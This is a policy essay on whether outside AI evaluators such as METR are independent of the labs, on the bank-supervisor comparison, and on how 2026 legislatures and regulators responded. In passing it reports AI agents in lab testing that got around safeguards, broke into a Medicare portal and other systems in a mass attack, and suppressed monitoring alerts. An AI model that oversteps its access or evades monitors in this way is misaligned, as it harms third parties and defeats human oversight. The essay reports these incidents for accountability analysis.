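*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) flatly answers no. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to staff at AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to give up the audit. METR refuses cash from laboratories but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges estimates is worth millions of dollars. It has also received $10 million through a RAND programme whose funder, Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR, but concedes that this is unprovable.

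METR's public criticism of Anthropic is the best reply to concerns about its personal ties to the company. An evaluator that only wanted to please its friends would not have disputed Anthropic's account of its most sensitive research, and METR disclosed many of the facts that critics now use. But personal ties can have subtler effects than suppressing a finding, as Short and colleagues suspected of the auditors who kept returning to the same garment factories. In both reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion about catastrophic risk. It may well have been right, but the conclusion would be more convincing if a second evaluator without those ties also reached it.

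Rules on conflicts of interest could help, but the current ones are narrow. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has published a standard called AEF-1, which Transluce plans to follow. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that its employment question covers only jobs held at the company during the evaluation. The answer for METR's acceleration study was "No", although one person on the study was discussing a job with Anthropic. The journal PNAS asks its authors about competing interests from the previous four years. METR disclosed the job talks itself, in the list that Bak-Coleman draws on, but it had no reason under the standard to replace the person.

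Goodfire's position is also awkward. Anthropic invested in it in 2025, and it now works inside OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. According to press reports that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than assessment, which fits OpenAI's statement that the work is mainly for its own researchers. Such work could make models safer, but it does little to inform anyone outside OpenAI.

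Refusing fees removes one pressure that affected auditors in Gujarat. It does not change who chooses the evaluator, and access can influence an evaluator much as a fee can. METR's reputation now rests partly on seeing things that others cannot, so losing its access at Anthropic would hurt it even if it lost no income. The companies could reduce this pressure by promising not to dismiss an evaluator before a fixed term ends. Transluce's published terms describe how to appeal over access and redactions, but they do not protect against early dismissal.

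Six people are also very few for a company with thousands of employees. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell supports the scheme but warns that a team this small will spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. He says such auditors find real problems in the areas they reach, and readers mistake this for assurance about everything else. METR's acceleration study avoided some of this difficulty because its question was narrow. A general check on whether Anthropic keeps its safety promises would need many more people.

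### The staff OpenAI dismissed

In October OpenAI fired three employees. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information, and disputed that it was punishing cooperation with outsiders. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a copy of a CNBC article, gives both accounts. It also quotes Balesni's claim that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and feared OpenAI would search their phones.

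The two accounts may describe the same events. An employee who tells an evaluator something useful may break a confidentiality rule, and the company can enforce that rule without objecting to evaluation itself. The public evidence does not show what the three shared or whether OpenAI treated similar breaches the same way. But even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, they could discourage staff from talking to evaluators, because other employees cannot see the evidence either.

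Any embedded evaluator needs informants inside the company as much as the regulator did at Peach Bottom. Documents and computer logs can replace some of their testimony, but an evaluator often needs an employee to explain which logs matter. SB 53's whistleblower protection does not cover reports to private evaluators, so the evaluators' contracts would have to specify what employees may tell them. OpenAI's November terms do so for Apollo, mostly by limiting whom Apollo may speak to and what it may publish.

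### The comparison with bank supervisors

Amodei's essay compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks, and Anthropic repeated the comparison when it announced METR's access. The two groups have similar daily routines. American bank examiners can have desks at the bank, read internal documents and question staff without waiting for the annual accounts.

Bank examiners have a very different legal position from METR's. Federal law gives examiners the right to inspect a bank's affairs, and anyone who corruptly obstructs an examination can go to prison for up to five years. Banking agencies can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it, and remove its executives. A bank can move to another agency by changing its type of licence, but it cannot operate without a supervisor. METR is in Anthropic's offices because Anthropic invited it, and Gyges argues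 that Anthropic could withdraw the invitation at any time.

Anthropic is free to refuse government evaluators and has already refused one. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had worked together before. The article appeared two days before Amodei published his essay. Anthropic may have had good reasons, but a bank must admit its examiner even when it has good reasons to refuse.

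Bank examiners also face stricter rules about taking jobs at the banks they oversee. A federal examiner negotiating for a job at a bank must normally stay out of decisions that affect it, and a senior examiner must wait a year before joining a bank they recently supervised. Under these rules, the METR employee who was discussing a job with Anthropic would have had to step aside. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors do include a section on cooling-off periods.

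Unlike bank examiners, whose findings are generally confidential, METR can publish its concerns, though it cannot make a laboratory fix anything. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings against it, according to the Federal Reserve's own review, which also concluded that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. They had legal power over the bank but used it slowly, and the public did not know enough to complain.

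A statute could combine a bank examiner's right of entry with METR's right to publish. The June draft of the federal bill came close, since it would have penalised developers that denied their verifiers access. But it let the developer choose the verifier, whereas a bank cannot choose which examiner its agency sends.

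## What legislatures, prosecutors and regulators did while the industry built its own schemes, 2026

METR can publish its worries about Anthropic, but only a public authority can force a laboratory to hand over records, pay a fine or stop a practice. In 2026 California, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the European Commission began to use such powers on AI laboratories, and Australia promised to create new ones. Meanwhile, President Trump and the Speaker of the House preferred to leave safety to the companies. The year's events are therefore a rough test of the critics' claim about political pre-emption.

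### What the claim predicts

If AI laboratories' own safety schemes replace outside regulation, bills should stall or lose their strongest parts once a scheme appears, and the officials responsible should cite it as a reason. It would count against this claim if officials pressed ahead anyway, cited the failure of voluntary measures as a reason for law, or had opposed regulation on other grounds before the scheme existed.

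A stalled AI safety bill is weak evidence that the industry's own schemes influenced Congress, because most bills fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a bill has a 90% chance of failing in a given year if the schemes have no effect on Congress, and a 95% chance if they do. A failure is then only $0.95/0.90 \approx 1.06$ times as likely if the schemes have an effect. An official's stated reason is better evidence. If officials would cite a scheme 30% of the time when it had changed their decision, and 10% of the time when it was only a convenient excuse, an official citing the scheme triples the odds that it mattered.

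### Reasons to wait in Washington

Opposition in Washington to AI regulation predates the White House Accord and the plan for SAFA, the industry's standards body. In late 2025 the White House was pressing Congress for a federal framework to replace separate state rules, according to Fox News' *State-level AI rules survive — for now — as Senate sinks moratorium*. According to Fox News' *Johnson says US will win AI race*, Speaker Mike Johnson said in March 2026 that America would win if government resisted "the siren song of control" and industry acted as a "patriotic partner". He wanted a single national framework that did not smother the market with red tape.

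Johnson gave much the same reasons in September, when the laboratories' leaders called for a slowdown. TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* reports that in an interview on 13 September he warned that Congress could "smother American innovation" and that a moratorium would let China catch up. NEPM's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) quotes him saying of the laboratories two days later, "They don't need the government to tell them to slow it down". The second remark is closer to what critics predicted, because Johnson treated the companies' ability to restrain themselves as a reason for government to stay out. But he was referring to their freedom to slow down and did not mention a private scheme.

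Trump's position owed even less to the industry's plans, because he doubted the danger and so needed no private scheme as a reason to do nothing. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that on 14 September he called the idea of AI destroying the world a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought rules that would bankrupt them.

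The best evidence for pre-emption comes from 29 September, the day of the Accord. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Johnson did not commit to any legislation after the White House meeting, but praised the industry's "statement of principles" and its "robust internal controls". ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) quotes him as saying that the voluntary commitments set "expectations". When a reporter asked why anyone should trust technology executives to regulate themselves, Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people."

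The Speaker largely controls which bills reach the House floor, so it matters that he talked about the Accord instead of a bill. But he did not say that he would have supported a law if there had been no Accord, and his statements since March suggest that he would not have.

Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, came closer to putting private rules first. He told reporters that the work should start by convening the industry to find out what "self-imposed regs" it could operate under, perhaps with some form of certification, and that state legislatures could learn from the result. Critics would take this as waiting for the industry to finish, while defenders would see a plan to use a private standard as the draft of a public one.

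On the same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a safety bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. His bill would have created a board in the Commerce Department with enforceable standards and access to new models at least 45 days before release. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. The reasons Roll Call reported did not depend on the Accord. Cruz thought the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, wanted a role for "independent judges", and insisted that a federal law also deal with the patchwork of state laws.

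Cruz was also still working on a catastrophic-risk bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Senate majority leader, John Thune. Thune had said two weeks earlier that guardrails for frontier models "make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). So the Republican leaders of the two chambers disagreed about whether to legislate, although both knew about the same private plans.

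NEPM reported that Democrats also seemed content to wait, because they expected the elections to give them control of one or both chambers from January. Some of the autumn delay therefore came from people who wanted a law and thought they could write a better one later.

### Stronger bills after the election

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. That figure overstates how many people voted on AI safety, because the question also covered data centres, which many communities oppose for their demand for power and water.

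Another poll, specifically about AI, found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, and eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. After three years of voluntary commitments, the public was evidently still not persuaded that the companies could do this alone.

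Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI by early December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. Three House members circulated a draft SAFE AI Act, and Representative Lori Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, although the July version of the FRONTIER Act had limited what states could require.

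These bills became more demanding in the two months after the Accord, which is the opposite of what political pre-emption predicts. But introducing a bill is easy for a party that cannot yet pass it. Most laws need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, and the new majorities are too small to override a veto. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump encourages "self-policing" and has resisted anything that might hinder the industry. If he vetoes a bill in 2027 and cites the Accord as the reason, that will be much stronger evidence for the critics than anything Johnson said in September.

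### Australia and the Medicare portal

In 2025 Australia abandoned plans for a dedicated AI act and kept relying on voluntary standards and existing law. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese changed course in July 2026, promising legislation to set national AI standards, which would reach parliament in early 2027. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI, data centre laws in policy pivot* reports that the announcement dealt largely with data centres and payment for artists. It also quotes Kimberlee Weatherall of the University of Sydney, who was not surprised by the change because "merely aspiration and voluntary standards aren't doing a lot".

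The government did not yet know that in June an OpenAI agent had entered a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reports that a prototype model got around its safeguards during training and reached a part of the site that held private files. OpenAI told the government in September by emailing a general inbox that staff checked once a day. Mayger's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026) reports that the agent did not obtain sensitive personal data. Albanese accepted that the direct consequences were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*).

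On 10 November his government announced that frontier AI companies would face mandatory duties if they wanted to operate in Australia. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six. Companies would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation of their models
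- report incidents to the government rapidly
- maintain and publish safety frameworks
- adapt as the standards change

Several of these duties would turn the laboratories' own practices into law. The leading companies already publish frameworks, and Anthropic and OpenAI now admit outside evaluators, but they can change the framework or refuse an evaluator, as Anthropic refused Britain's AI Security Institute in September. Under the Australian plan, a company that refused could face "significant penalties" from a new regulator. The Australian government has also accepted advice to consider a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models doing harm, a sanction that a standards body like SAFA could not impose.

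The Australian plan is still only an announcement. The government has not published a draft bill, defined a frontier company, set the penalties or said how much access an independent evaluator would get. The Medicare incident plausibly explains the safety duties and the regulator, but the July promise shows that it cannot explain why Australia decided to legislate on AI at all. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* traces the regulator to the investigation that followed the incident, and a parliamentary committee recommended all six duties in October.

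### California takes OpenAI to court

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. A coalition of attorneys general had already responded to the attack in August by demanding answers from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

Bonta's case does not depend on a law written for AI. Under the state's Unfair Competition Law, he alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*). He also argues that the testing was a public nuisance, a legal wrong that affects a community or a considerable number of people, because the possible harm outweighed the social value of testing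 unsafely. His office says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)).

Bonta wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works, take away any profits from the alleged misconduct, and fine each defendant $2,500 per violation. If the court counted only the 80 or so times when OpenAI has said it lost control of agents in testing, the penalty would be about $200,000 per defendant. It could be far larger if the court counted misleading statements to individual customers. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change its practices could matter more than either sum, because disobeying it would risk punishment for contempt.

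OpenAI responded to California's lawsuit by saying that every major laboratory has the same problem and that the state had singled it out. It pointed to its stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it had published, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

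Those reports also helped Bonta, which is an example of diagonal accountability in Bovens's sense. His complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts, and its later finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI also supplied the count of 80 incidents in response to the attorney general's office. The complaint's figure of about 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack matches the one METR published in August.

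It could also make companies say less next time. To address this problem, the Australian review recommended exploring limits on how authorities may use what a company reports about an incident. Such a limit would encourage early warnings, but one that was too broad would resemble the safe harbour in California's first verifier bill and protect a careless company. The November announcement did not mention such a limit.

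OpenAI set up a safety committee in 2024. When California Attorney General Rob Bonta cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement that required a committee to review each model's safety and security. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) relays this from POLITICO. The committee did not prevent the July attack, which suggests that making a company's own safety practice binding is not enough if the practice is weak.

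### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

On 30 September, the day after the Accord, the FTC confirmed an inquiry into AI laboratories that had been under way for months. The agency can investigate companies for unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers. It had not then said whether it had found any violation, according to Keith (2026), *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*.

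Two weeks later, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. The demands ran to 50 pages and covered security failures, privacy, safeguards and marketing, and the agency later required testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*. The agency had taken these steps by late October but had announced no charges.

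The FTC can ask a federal court to enforce its demand for a laboratory's documents, whereas an embedded evaluator has to rely on a contract. The FTC's power to punish is narrower. For a first deceptive claim, it usually obtains an order against the company, and large fines follow only if the company breaks that order. This fits the Cato Institute's argument that the FTC could hold laboratories to their public promises, but a laboratory may avoid a large fine the first time it breaks one.

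The FTC issued its demands two weeks after the Accord, under a president who had just praised self-policing. This timing counts against a strong version of the critics' claim, in which a private scheme also protects companies from enforcement. But the evidence would be stronger if the FTC had opened the inquiry after the Accord, because dropping one that the press already knew about would have been awkward.

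### The European Commission's first requests

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026 and used them before the end of the month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests. In one, the Commission asked developers about safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models in use. In the other, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. A company that sends incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine, and if the answers are insufficient, the Commission can conduct its own evaluation of the model.

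In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The companies may have a good legal defence. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act covers models on the market but not those still in testing, and the agents escaped during testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market. If the courts reject the official's reading, the strictest AI law in force would not cover the most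 serious incidents of the year. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, suspected that some of the industry's warnings were marketing, but said that a company that considers its system very dangerous should not sell it (AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*).

The Act may have had an effect before the Commission could fine anyone. Officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their agents' attacks before telling the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Australia, which had no such law, learned of an attack on its website about three months late. The incidents differed, and OpenAI may have discovered the Australian one later, so the comparison is only weak evidence that a legal duty makes companies report sooner.

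### Why one year cannot show cause

Most of the official action in 2026, by California, the FTC and the Commission, used existing laws. These cases show that voluntary schemes did not stop enforcement, but they don't directly show whether such schemes hold off new laws, since legislators could still cite them when declining to pass any. Among these four governments, only Australia's promised a new frontier AI law, and it has yet to publish the bill.

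The Hugging Face attack gave the laboratories a reason to invite evaluators and prosecutors a reason to sue. OpenAI announced its four assessors the same week California filed its case, and ITPro describes the company as under pressure after the incidents. Private schemes and official action could therefore increase together even if each scheme made a law somewhat less likely. The prospect of a law could also encourage private schemes, since in Maxwell and colleagues' model an industry restrains itself more when a law looks more likely.

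A comparison between countries would help because the same companies sell the same models in all of them. Researchers could measure support for binding rules before and after the Accord in the United States and in a country whose government had no part in it:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{US}_{\text{after}} - \text{US}_{\text{before}}) - (\text{other}_{\text{after}} - \text{other}_{\text{before}}).$$

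Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share of legislators who favour binding rules rose from 40% to 50% in the United States and from 40% to 60% in the other country. The estimated effect of the Accord would be to lower American support by 10 percentage points, even though that support rose.

The estimate depends on the assumption that support would otherwise have risen equally in both places. Australia would be a poor choice for the comparison because it has no frontier laboratory to lose and an AI agent broke into its government's website. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, before SAFA or the Accord existed, so its case cannot show whether either would have prevented the law. A better test might take several countries without frontier laboratories and compare those that accept SAFA's certificates, once it begins to issue them, with those that do not.

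Private records could settle individual cases more directly. Givel's argument about Responsible Care relied on the chemical association's confidential documents. The equivalent for AI would be records of what the laboratories' lobbyists told members of Congress about SAFA and the Accord while the bills were pending.
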